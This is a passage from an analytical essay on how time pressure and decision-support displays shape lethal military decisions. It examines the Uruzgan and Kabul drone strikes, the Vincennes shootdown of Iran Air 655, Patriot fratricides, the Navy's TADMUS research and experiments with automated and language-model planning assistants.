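The UN mission in Afghanistan disagreed with that last point, writing that the presence of many civilians should have been apparent. It counted 74 civilian deaths, while an Afghan government commission counted 30 civilians among 99 dead. The European Court ruled only on Germany's investigation, which it found adequate.

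The prosecutor's reasoning also shows how the purpose of the strike affected Klein's options. Klein wanted to destroy the fuel and kill Taliban fighters. A low pass might have cleared people away before the pilots bombed the tankers, which would have served the first aim but not the second. The option was available and Klein rejected it, so the display had not hidden it from him.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

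On February 21, 2010, US helicopters in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan, attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

A Predator drone operated by a crew at a base in Nevada had been watching the convoy. A US special forces team was on the ground with Afghan soldiers, about seven miles from the vehicles according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The team's commander believed insurgents in the vehicles were trying to outflank the team and reinforce fighters nearby.

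The drone crew's reports reached the commander through several people, and the video had become a spoken summary by the time it informed the decision. *Rights and REDACTED*, a post on the geographer's blog Geographical Imaginations, notes that the released file contains transcripts of radio traffic between the aircrews and the ground commander, relayed by the commander's air controller. Command posts elsewhere in Afghanistan were also supposed to analyze the situation.

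The investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found faults along this whole chain. The drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or downplayed information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts failed to give the ground commander evidence and analysis that the vehicles weren't hostile. The commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were, which way they were heading or what they were likely to do.

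Uncertainty about a convoy's direction affects urgency. A convoy seven miles away and moving at 30 kilometers per hour could reach the team in about 23 minutes if it were driving toward them, but there would be no deadline if it were driving away.

McHale also found that the ground commander had shown "tactical patience" by letting the situation develop for several hours. The extra time didn't help, because it brought more reports from the same crew and little independent analysis. The commander may have taken the command posts' failure to object as agreement, although McHale's published findings don't include this interpretation. It is consistent with Ockerman and colleagues' point that when teams work at a distance, people often notice only silence from an overloaded colleague.

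Accounts differ in how much they blame the drone crew. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) emphasizes errors by both the crew and ground commanders. The US Air Force (2010), which had an interest in defending its crew, described problems across air units, special operations forces and operations centers. McHale's findings support the broader view. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. He also ordered training with standardized terminology for stressful situations, which should make people less likely to turn a doubtful observation into a definite one as they repeat it.

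Fuel can also create time pressure. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a later analysis from Geographical Imaginations, reports that at 5:31 a.m. the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned that it could stay only five more minutes without an order to fire. Helicopters eventually made the attack, so the warning may not have affected the outcome. As in Kunduz, though, the time limit came from the aircraft, not from what people on the ground were doing.

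### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an Islamic State suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces were trying to prevent another attack.

The main target was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. A US strike cell in Qatar had followed him as he drove around Kabul in a white Toyota Corolla. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the cell made a series of assumptions about him over eight hours.

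Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He found no violation of law and attributed the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The full report is classified, so outsiders can't check which of Ahmadi's actions the analysts misread, or when anyone raised doubts.

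Said also found evidence of a child at the site two minutes before the launch. According to The Washington Times (2021), he thought the analysts could easily have missed it. In remarks quoted in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, he said he had the "luxury of time" to study the data for weeks, while the strike cell had only hours with the same data. He also knew how the day had ended and what to look for, so his finding doesn't show that a careful analyst would have seen the child at the time.

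After the strike, officials continued to interpret evidence in light of the vehicle's original label. In a Pentagon briefing the next day, broadcast by CNN (2021), Major General Hank Taylor called the vehicle an imminent threat and cited significant secondary explosions, which military officials took as a sign that the car had been carrying explosives. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, later attributed the secondary explosion to a propane tank beside the car, according to Good Morning America. The second blast was some evidence for the original belief, because one is more likely if a car contains a bomb, but officials gave it too much weight before ruling out an ordinary cause.

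The Intercept (2021) interpreted this and other strikes as showing that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". Said's public findings concern only one strike and describe a failure to interpret the available information correctly.

### When longer watching helps

Hours of observation didn't prevent the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul. But these cases became public because civilians died. If a crew watches a suspicious group, realizes they are farmers and leaves, there is usually nothing to investigate.

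Troops interviewed across Afghanistan for the U.S. Department of Defense study described a number of incidents in which units waited or tried something other than force, often at greater risk to themselves. The public version redacts the details. The study also found that failing to wait when it was feasible had contributed to civilian casualties, especially when troops saw hostile intent in civilians who acted unexpectedly.

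There is some broader evidence that restraint worked. Until 2009, air strikes were the leading cause of civilian casualties attributed to US forces. That July, McChrystal issued new guidance on the use of force, and aircrews and ground units began to communicate more and examine each attack more closely. Civilian casualties from air attacks then fell through the first half of 2010, and one US counterterrorism force reduced the civilian casualties it caused while remaining as effective as before. Several things changed at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of watching for longer. Casualties from direct fire and from incidents such as those at checkpoints rose over the same period.

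Surveillance also helped US forces in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad, in 2008. According to the same study, they combined several sources of intelligence with precision weapons and new tactics, which let them attack a fleeting enemy in a crowded urban area while limiting the danger to civilians. Their use of several sources differs in an important way from what happened in Kunduz, where one informant supplied the key claim.

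Official reporting forms in Afghanistan commonly covered only bad news, so restraint went largely unrecorded. The study suggested counting the incidents in which troops held back and avoided casualties. Without that count, no one can compare how often a longer look prevents a mistaken strike with how often it makes viewers more confident in a mistake.

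## What makes a situation look urgent on a screen?

In Kunduz and Uruzgan, some of the time pressure came from aircraft running low on fuel. Air-defense crews get many of their deadlines from software that calculates how soon each aircraft on the radar could reach them. It shows this time as a number, a color or a position in a list. Radar measures movement well but can't measure intent, so the software also sets deadlines for responding to harmless aircraft.

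### From movement to minutes

A common measure is the time to closest approach. This is how long an object will take to reach its nearest point to a ship if neither changes course or speed. If r is the object's position relative to the ship and v is its velocity relative to the ship, then

t = −(r·v)/(v·v).

The dot means multiplying the matching components of the two vectors and adding the results. While the object approaches, r·v is negative, and the minus sign makes the time positive. A negative time means the object has already passed its nearest point.

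Take an aircraft 20 nautical miles north of a ship, flying straight at it at 360 knots (nautical miles per hour). Counting north as positive, r is 20 and v is −360, so

t = −(20 × −360)/(−360)² = 7,200/129,600 = 1/18 of an hour,

or 3 minutes 20 seconds.

The time to the nearest point doesn't show how close the aircraft will come. The predicted miss distance is the length of r + vt, which here is zero. A second aircraft at the same distance and speed, on a path that passes 5 nautical miles from the ship, would reach its nearest point in 3 minutes 14 seconds, so a list sorted only by time would rank it above the aircraft flying straight at the ship.

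Errors in the measured course affect the predicted miss distance much more than the predicted time to closest approach. If the first aircraft's true course differs from the estimate by 10 degrees, the time changes by only 3 seconds, but the miss distance goes from zero to about 3.5 nautical miles. At long range, software can therefore predict when an aircraft will be closest more reliably than whether it is heading for the ship.

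### Thresholds and colors

A display might color an aircraft's track amber when the aircraft is less than 6 minutes away and red when it is less than 3. An aircraft 3 minutes 20 seconds away would be amber. If someone raises the red threshold to 4 minutes, its track immediately turns red, although the aircraft is flying just as it was before. A commander who sees the new red track may think the aircraft has changed its behavior.

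Whether a display ranks aircraft by time or by distance also affects which one looks more urgent. A helicopter 10 nautical miles away and approaching at 90 knots needs 6 minutes 40 seconds to arrive, twice as long as the jet at 20 nautical miles. A display that ranks by distance would still put the helicopter first.

One way to choose a warning threshold is to add up how long the crew needs. It might take 60 seconds to warn an aircraft and wait for a reply, another 60 to check its identity, and 40 for a missile to reach it. That totals 2 minutes 40 seconds, so a 3-minute threshold leaves 20 seconds to spare and a 4-minute threshold leaves 80. But the longer threshold also produces more warnings. If traffic is spread evenly and moves at similar speeds, nearly 80 percent more aircraft will be within 4 minutes' flying time than within 3.

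### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the encounter from the ship's data tapes. The ship's radar first detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, just after takeoff. The airliner came steadily closer on a constant bearing, as an attacker would, because its route passed almost over the ship. About seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds of that time, according to a passage from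 the report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

How long Rogers had to decide depended on what the aircraft was. The investigation gives the ranges of some weapons that Iran had or might have used. For an aircraft 20 nautical miles away and closing at 360 knots, slightly slower than Flight 655 at the end, they imply very different deadlines:

| Assumed aircraft | Distance at which it could attack | Time left |
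|---|---|---|
| Fighter with Maverick missiles | Up to 13 nautical miles | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| F-14 modified to carry unguided bombs | About 2 nautical miles | 3 minutes |
| Airliner | None | No deadline |

The radar measurements are identical in all three rows. (The investigation found no record of an F-14 making such a bombing attack, only that it was possible.)

Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. As in Uruzgan, he received more bad information while he waited. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, when it was actually climbing. He gave the order to fire when the airliner was about 10 nautical miles away.

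The ship's combat system, Aegis, accurately recorded the aircraft's steady climb and its Mode III identification code, but the investigation doesn't support the claim in some recent papers that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. Airliners transmit Mode III codes, but US forces had also seen Iranian military aircraft use them, so the code alone couldn't show that this aircraft was an airliner. In an endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* reported that Pentagon experts had known for years that systems built to shoot down unseen aircraft had no sure way of identifying them.

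The label on the track was wrong. It began as "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew changed it to F-14. Aegis had correct data about the aircraft's movement.

The displays were partly at fault. The four large screens that Rogers and the senior officers watched couldn't show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen. The equipment for reading identification codes had a search area that did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, and the operator had left it over the airport. It briefly picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from a plane on the ground, and the operator attached that code to Flight 655.

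Crew members then made errors that the displays could have corrected. One kept reporting a descent while his own screen showed a climb. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same information on his console, but passed on the report without looking. He later testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. A Navy medical team suggested that the first man's mind, already convinced an F-14 was attacking, had rejected the numbers that didn't fit. This is close to the reverse of automation bias, since both men relied on a human account over a correct machine reading.

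Procedures had removed some checks. Rogers had moved an experienced air-defense officer to a seat beside him, and a much less experienced officer took over the old post, so nobody there could double-check the operators. The ship's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The regional command had first sent airline schedules to ships in the Gulf only five days earlier, and Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late.

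Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at that height and distance could attack even while climbing. He recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, but by his own reasoning this might not have saved the flight. Both men defended Rogers's decision, but they were judging their own forces and did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

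### Rare threats and frequent alarms

Most aircraft near a warship are harmless, and this limits what any alarm can achieve. Suppose software monitors 1,000 tracks, 5 of them hostile. It raises an alarm for 95 percent of the hostile tracks and, by mistake, for 5 percent of the rest. On average it will flag 4.75 hostile tracks and 49.75 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

4.75/(4.75 + 49.75) ≈ 9 percent.

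Catching every hostile track would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the software would have to flag fewer than 1 in 200 harmless tracks.

The same arithmetic applied to the mislabeled trucks in the previous section, but the crew must also attend to an alarm immediately. If each takes a minute to check, the crew will spend nearly an hour on alarms, about 50 minutes of it on harmless aircraft. There is roughly a 40% chance that an operator's first ten alarms will all be false. The operator can then reasonably expect the eleventh to be false too, and may check it more slowly or less carefully, or turn off the sound. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

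An operator who ignores half of the alarms at random saves half the work but catches only about 2.4 of the 5 hostile tracks. Using a second source of evidence to decide which alarms to drop would be better.

People may also learn a misleading base rate from the cases they handle. In the month before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 airline flights passed through one regional control center in a single week that July. A crew could easily conclude from the challenges that any aircraft suspicious enough to challenge was almost certainly military, which would mislead them about an airliner that someone had singled out by mistake.

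### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries faced an even more lopsided mix during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to occur eventually. Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado for a missile in March and a US Navy F/A-18 for one in April, and shot down both aircraft, killing three people.

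A British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found a different combination of errors from those on the Vincennes. This time the software applied the wrong label. As the Tornado descended toward its base in Kuwait, its flight path met Patriot's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew saw a missile coming at them on the screen.

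The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms. The battery had no working communications link to its headquarters, which might have helped identify the aircraft, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

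The two cases therefore call for different remedies. A clearer view of the data would have contradicted what the Vincennes crew believed, but the Patriot crew needed narrower classification criteria or an on-screen indication that the missile label was based only on a flight path.

People can also be right to discount an alarm. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American nuclear missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov compared the alarm with what he expected an attack to look like, which the Patriot crew had little time or training to do. His reasoning would have failed against an enemy who opened with a small strike.

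### The Navy's TADMUS prototype

After the loss of Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, to study how stress affects tactical decisions and to design better displays.

Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, began by studying the errors crews made with ordinary equipment. They put ten teams through simulated encounters in the Persian Gulf, where 120 to 180 background contacts at once were not unusual. Observers counted 148 errors. In the largest group, 33 errors, teams lost track of the overall situation. In another 21, nobody acted on information that a teammate had passed on, and in 15 the team was slow to notice or respond to an important contact.

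Baseline tests in the program also found that officers misremembered climbing aircraft as descending and confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. The altitude error on the Vincennes was not a freak event, since experienced officers made the same kind of mistake in a laboratory, without the danger of combat.

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the resulting prototype. It was for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who decide how to respond to a threat. Three of its features directly affect how urgent a situation looks.

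A priority list ranks the contacts that need attention. It shows each contact's most recent alert and next action due, and marks that action as immediate, "watch" or low priority. The list is meant to stop a crew from forgetting one contact while dealing with another.

The second feature, the response manager, lists the actions that standing orders call for against a selected aircraft, such as sending a warning or preparing decoys. Each action has a bar on a distance scale, running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would be useful. A pointer marks the aircraft's current distance, and colors show which actions the crew has already taken. If the bar for a warning ran from 40 to 25 nautical miles, a crew facing an aircraft at 360 knots would have 2 minutes 30 seconds to send it. Unlike a single red or amber color, the bars show the window for each action, so the crew can see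 which action is due now and which can wait.

The third feature lists the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, and any assumptions the conclusion requires. For example, the captain may have to assume that the aircraft is armed before calling it a threat. Seeing that assumption written down might prompt the captain to send a friendly aircraft to look, which adds an option besides shooting and waiting.

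Hutchins and her coauthors class all of these as status displays but acknowledge that some also work as command displays. The response manager shows which action to take, and the pointer shows why to take it now.

### Did the prototype help?

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a test of an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

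Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. The difference disappeared by the late stage, perhaps because the critical contacts had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They warned aircraft and aimed fire-control radar at them about as often as without it, so the prototype doesn't appear to have made them more provocative in general.

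Teams using the prototype also spent less time reading out sensor data to each other. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clear something up, and questions about speed, altitude and identity became less common. Observers checked once a minute, and officers were looking at the prototype in 66 percent of those checks. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

These are good results from experienced users, but Morrison and colleagues helped design the prototype they tested. They also couldn't separate the effects of its parts, so the benefit may have come from a clearer altitude readout rather than from the bars or the list of evidence. Nor did they report how many harmless aircraft the teams wrongly engaged. That kind of error led to the program, and a display that speeds up defensive action could make it more common.

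*The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision* (St. John, 1998) describes a later experiment that isolated the response manager. Sixteen Navy officers looked at printed screens of aircraft behaving somewhat provocatively and had up to 15 seconds to give an order about each aircraft. One version of the screen listed every standard response. Another listed only those suited to the aircraft's presumed type, which for a presumed airliner or civilian helicopter meant five mild, defensive steps. The officers could order something that wasn't on the list.

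When officers saw only the short list for a presumed civilian aircraft, they gave milder orders, though they rated the aircraft just as threatening as before on a scale from 1 to 7. The list affected the orders of officers with more air-defense experience as much as those of the others.

A third version showed all the responses and marked the recommended ones with color. Officers using it gave much the same orders as those who saw the full list without colors. St. John concluded that leaving options out had more influence than recommending some. Of the ten officers he asked, seven preferred the colored version and none preferred the short list.

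The scoring exaggerates the result somewhat, because all five steps on the civilian list counted as zero for aggressiveness, so an officer who stayed within the list could not score higher. For presumed enemy aircraft, the choice of list made no significant difference, although an earlier experiment had found an effect there too. Milder orders may also be right for a civilian aircraft. But the software could classify an attacker as civilian, or an airliner as an enemy, and remove the appropriate responses from the list.

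### When a display adds to the rush

Displays meant to save time can also make people feel more hurried. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015), 62 university students performed a simplified version of a Canadian frigate's air defense work. In each four-minute scenario, 27 aircraft appeared, up to 10 at a time. The students had to classify each one as hostile, uncertain or harmless, rate how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and shoot those down.

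The ratings were based on time to closest approach, with thresholds of 15 and 30 seconds, so the aircraft 3 minutes 20 seconds away would be in the least urgent category, though many real crews would already be working on it.

One group had no aid. A second had a timeline on which each aircraft was a bar sliding toward a red line marked "now". The third had a table that logged every change on the radar, modeled on CHEX, the change-detection tool described earlier. In half of the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the students answered three questions, simulating a superior's request for information. No aircraft became hostile during the break or in the 20 seconds before or after it, so the break didn't cause the students to miss an attack.

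| Result | No aid | Timeline | Change table |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action after an interruption | 2.1 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Defense of the ship, compared with no aid | – | Significantly worse | Worse, but not significantly |
| Felt time pressure, compared with no aid | – | No significant difference | Significantly higher |

Both aids slowed the students' return to the task by less than a second, and decision times also took longer to recover. Without an aid, students were back to their normal speed within 40 seconds of the interruption, while with either aid they still tended to be slower at that point, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

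Students with the timeline defended the ship less well, letting hostile aircraft get closer before destroying them, whether or not an interruption had blanked the screen. Interruptions made the group without an aid feel more rushed, but not the other two groups, whose ratings were already high.

Eye tracking suggests a reason. In the 40 seconds after an interruption, students looked at the timeline only 7 percent of the time and at the change table 5 percent, so time spent reading the aids can't explain much of the delay. But students with an aid mostly looked at the center of the radar, while those without one looked much more at its edges and shifted their gaze between parts of the screen more often. Hodgetts and colleagues think the extra workload may have narrowed the students' attention. A student watching the center could miss an aircraft coming in from the edge until it was close,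 which would fit the weaker defense.

Differences in experience and tasks may explain part of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of results. The Navy teams already knew the work, and the prototype reduced how much they had to say and remember. The students were learning a new game in a two-hour session, and an aid gave them one more thing to learn. They showed no sign of catching up during the session, but four scenarios in each comparison may be too few to show it. CHEX had done well in tests where people only had to notice changes, but a similar, simpler tool did badly when people also had to classify aircraft and shoot.

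## Does a faster tool give a commander more time or less?

The aids in the frigate study only reorganized information that students could already see. Newer tools could save much more time because they take over work that used to occupy a whole staff. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites estimates that finding and analyzing a target could take minutes instead of hours. But the commander may not get the time that a faster tool saves.

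### Four cases in an hour

Suppose a commander has 60 minutes to decide whether to strike a suspected enemy headquarters, and the staff needs 45 of them to collect reports and prepare options. That leaves 15 minutes for judgment. If software cuts that work to 5 minutes, the commander has 55 minutes to weigh the decision.

Now suppose four cases arrive in the same hour and the team handles them one after another. Each case gets 15 minutes, and preparation takes 5 of them. The commander has 10 minutes to judge each case, less than before the team had the software.

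If n cases share a window of W minutes and each takes p minutes to prepare, the time left to judge each one is

W/n − p.

With three cases the commander has the original 15 minutes, and with twelve there is no time left. Preparing the cases in parallel helps a little. If the software prepares all four at once, the commander has 55 minutes left, or 13 minutes 45 seconds per case.

The commander can also lose the saved time without any extra cases. A superior who knows that preparation takes 5 minutes may ask for a decision in 20, which again leaves 15 for judgment. A rival with similar software may also shorten the window by acting sooner.

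Four cases at 10 minutes each still add up to 40 minutes of judgment, compared with 15 under the old method, when the staff could have prepared only one case. This is an improvement if the force would otherwise have struck the other three after a hasty look. But if it would have left them alone, the software has added three decisions about using force, each with less thought than the one case used to get.

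### Who gets the saved time?

A commander is most likely to keep the saved time when nobody on their own side controls the deadline. Suppose an enemy missile will land in 25 minutes, and analysts need 8 minutes to confirm the launch. If software lets them confirm it in 2, their country's leaders have 23 minutes to respond instead of 17, and no superior can take away the extra 6 minutes by asking for more work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI in missile warning could "buy back time" by recognizing a launch faster, which could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false alarm.

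Quick analysis might also protect civilians. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take all feasible precautions and to assess information from all available sources. A commander with 15 minutes can't read 60 intelligence reports, but software might find the one that mentions a school. The ICRC acknowledges this argument in its comments on Holland Michel's report. In Kunduz, Colonel Klein's staff kept calling the same informant, and a tool that quickly found a second source might have helped them more than extra time with the first.

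*Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002) states the opposing view most clearly. In it, Woods draws on observations of people at work in several fields to propose a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement to work faster or take on more, until they are again at the limit of what they can handle. One of his examples comes from a history of the Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner, who found that when equipment was designed to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, commanders used it to demand more from its operators.

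Woods also calls it a myth that a machine can take over a person's job and leave everything else unchanged. The calculation that turned 15 minutes into 55 depends on this assumption. Staff officers who spend 45 minutes preparing a case are also thinking about it, and one of them may notice that two reports came from the same source. If the software skips that scrutiny, the commander has to spend some of the saved time on it or decide without it.

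A ready answer may also make waiting look worse. While the staff is still working, a commander can wait without appearing to hesitate. Once a finished plan is on the screen, everyone can see that the commander is holding it up, so waiting 20 minutes for another drone looks like delay. This is plausible, but none of the experiments below tested it.

Woods's law is hard to test in its general form because it doesn't specify how much of the saved time people will use up or how soon. It seems most likely to hold where an organization controls both its deadlines and its caseload. A targeting headquarters can look for more targets, and its superiors decide how quickly they want results, whereas a missile-warning center can't choose how many missiles arrive. The published case for Maven cites targets struck as well as labor saved, which suggests that some of the saved time goes to additional targets.

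Commanders could protect some of the time with a rule limiting how many cases they consider each hour. In the example, a limit of two would give each case 25 minutes of judgment, though the other two would have to wait. The ICRC recommends preserving enough time for deliberation, and notes that armed forces already recognize "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

### Replanning a strike in 90 seconds

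People may also use software more when they are short of time. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants assign Tomahawk cruise missiles on several ships to planned missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment. Participants also tried to cover the most important missions, use missiles with a good chance of hitting, and take them from ships due back in port soon.

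Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or have the software do it. The software's plans always met the equipment requirements but usually weren't the best possible, and the researchers told them so.

Each person completed two five-minute scenarios. One ran without interruption. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. The researchers analyzed data from 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

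Participants used the automation significantly more in the rushed scenario. The odds of making more calls to it doubled (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if half of a group would use a tool at least once under normal conditions, doubling the odds would raise that share to two-thirds.

The quality of the plans didn't change significantly, and neither did the way people worked. Three common sequences of actions (for example, browsing the missiles, selecting one and creating a match) made up about 85 percent of all interactions and were about as frequent in both scenarios.

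The rushed scenario also required people to plan twice, so some of the extra calls may reflect the second plan rather than the shortage of time. Use of the automation didn't differ significantly during the first three and a half minutes. This suggests the new orders caused the increase, but it doesn't separate the effect of the added work from that of the added pressure.

In interviews afterward, several participants said they should have used the automation after the new orders but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others avoided it because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that the change hurt these participants most. The participant with the best result in the rushed scenario let the software make a new plan, then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

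That participant used the tool as its supporters hope commanders will, leaving the routine work to the software and spending the remaining seconds on an improvement. But others with the same fast tool didn't think of the improvement in time. More practice might have helped, since people did better in their second scenario and the researchers suspected they had given participants too little training. Trained Navy planners might also behave differently.

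### A language-model assistant for site security

In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that offered advice unprompted, whereas people in the strike-planning study had to ask for help. The researchers came from CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

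Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a simulated secure site. They had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Possible threats included intruders, attacks, environmental hazards and false alarms. Participants had to send a unit to investigate each threat, then send whatever was needed to resolve it.

At low demand, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes. At high demand there were fourteen, and several could be active at once. Each participant worked at both levels with and without the assistant, and the researchers varied the order to balance out the effects of practice.

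The assistant combined three language models. At the start, the first wrote an overall plan that participants didn't see. Within about ten seconds of a new event, the second suggested a next step, such as sending a guard to help a lost civilian. The third answered typed questions.

After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. One of its scales is temporal demand, a rating of how rushed the task felt.

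| Average result | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal demand | 30.5 | 53.0 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| Overall workload | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time until someone investigated a threat | 41 seconds | 48 seconds | 73 seconds | 73 seconds |
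| Time spent looking at the simulation | 363 seconds | 269 seconds | 386 seconds | 312 seconds |

The clearest effect on performance was that, at high demand, participants investigated fewer threats with the assistant. They investigated an average of between 9 and 10 of the 14 threats with it and nearly 12 without it. They resolved about 6 either way, with no statistically significant difference. The paper concludes that performance was comparable across conditions. That is fair for threats resolved, but at a real site an uninvestigated intruder could be a serious failure.

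Eye tracking suggests why this happened. Participants spent about 20 percent of their time looking at the assistant, or 90 to 110 seconds per scenario, and looked less at the simulation and the window showing reports from their units. They asked the assistant only roughly one specific question per scenario, so they probably spent most of this time reading its suggestions.

The evidence that the assistant made people feel rushed is weaker. With the assistant, average temporal demand rose by 22.5 points at low demand and by 4 points at high demand, and the paper reports a significant overall effect of the assistant (p = 0.019). But paired tests with and without the assistant were not significant at either demand level.

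Several of the printed statistics also don't fit together. An F value compares the size of an effect with the random variation around it. With the paper's degrees of freedom, F would need to be at least about 4.1 to be significant by the usual standard. For the assistant's effect on temporal demand, the paper reports an F of 0.39 and a p value of 0.019, but that F would give a p value of about 0.54. The paper reports the same F for the effect of high demand, so these numbers may belong to a different test. The degrees of freedom are also those for 40 people tested once each, although the study tested 10 people four times each.

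Other results in the paper have the same mismatch, including the overall effects in the eye-tracking data. The drop in threats investigated doesn't depend on these figures. A separate paired test supports it (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), and its printed values are consistent with each other.

The experiment was a hard test for an assistant in some ways. The participants were new to the task, which was simple enough to do without advice. The assistant had no information about where the units were, presented its suggestions in dense text, and sometimes gave false information, such as an invented location for the main entrance and a claim that more armed units were available. But because the first model had access to the scenario files, it could reveal upcoming threats to users who asked, which should have helped the people who used it.

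The models are also old. Newer ones would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but people would still have to read their advice. Hall's RAPTOR display used graphics instead of text and lowered its users' workload ratings, so the text format may be part of the problem.

The site-security task had no long preparation job for the software to take over, so the assistant could save little time, and reading its output took at least a sixth of a ten-minute scenario. The experiment can't show what would happen if a tool saved a staff 40 minutes, but it does show that anyone calculating the savings should subtract the time spent reading and checking the tool's output. In the 60-minute example, 10 minutes of checking per case would leave no time for judgment once four cases arrived.

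### Time before and after the advice

When people get extra time may matter as much as how much they get. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, summarizes earlier research showing that people relied more on an AI's suggestion if they had little time to observe the situation before they saw the suggestion. That research also found that people with enough time afterward evaluated the suggestion better and were less likely to follow it blindly.

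If the same is true of commanders, one with 55 minutes might spend the first 10 looking at the video and original reports before opening the software's recommendation. This would help the commander form an independent view and still leave 45 minutes to question the advice. A tool that shows its recommendation first would lose that benefit, even if it left the commander just as much time.

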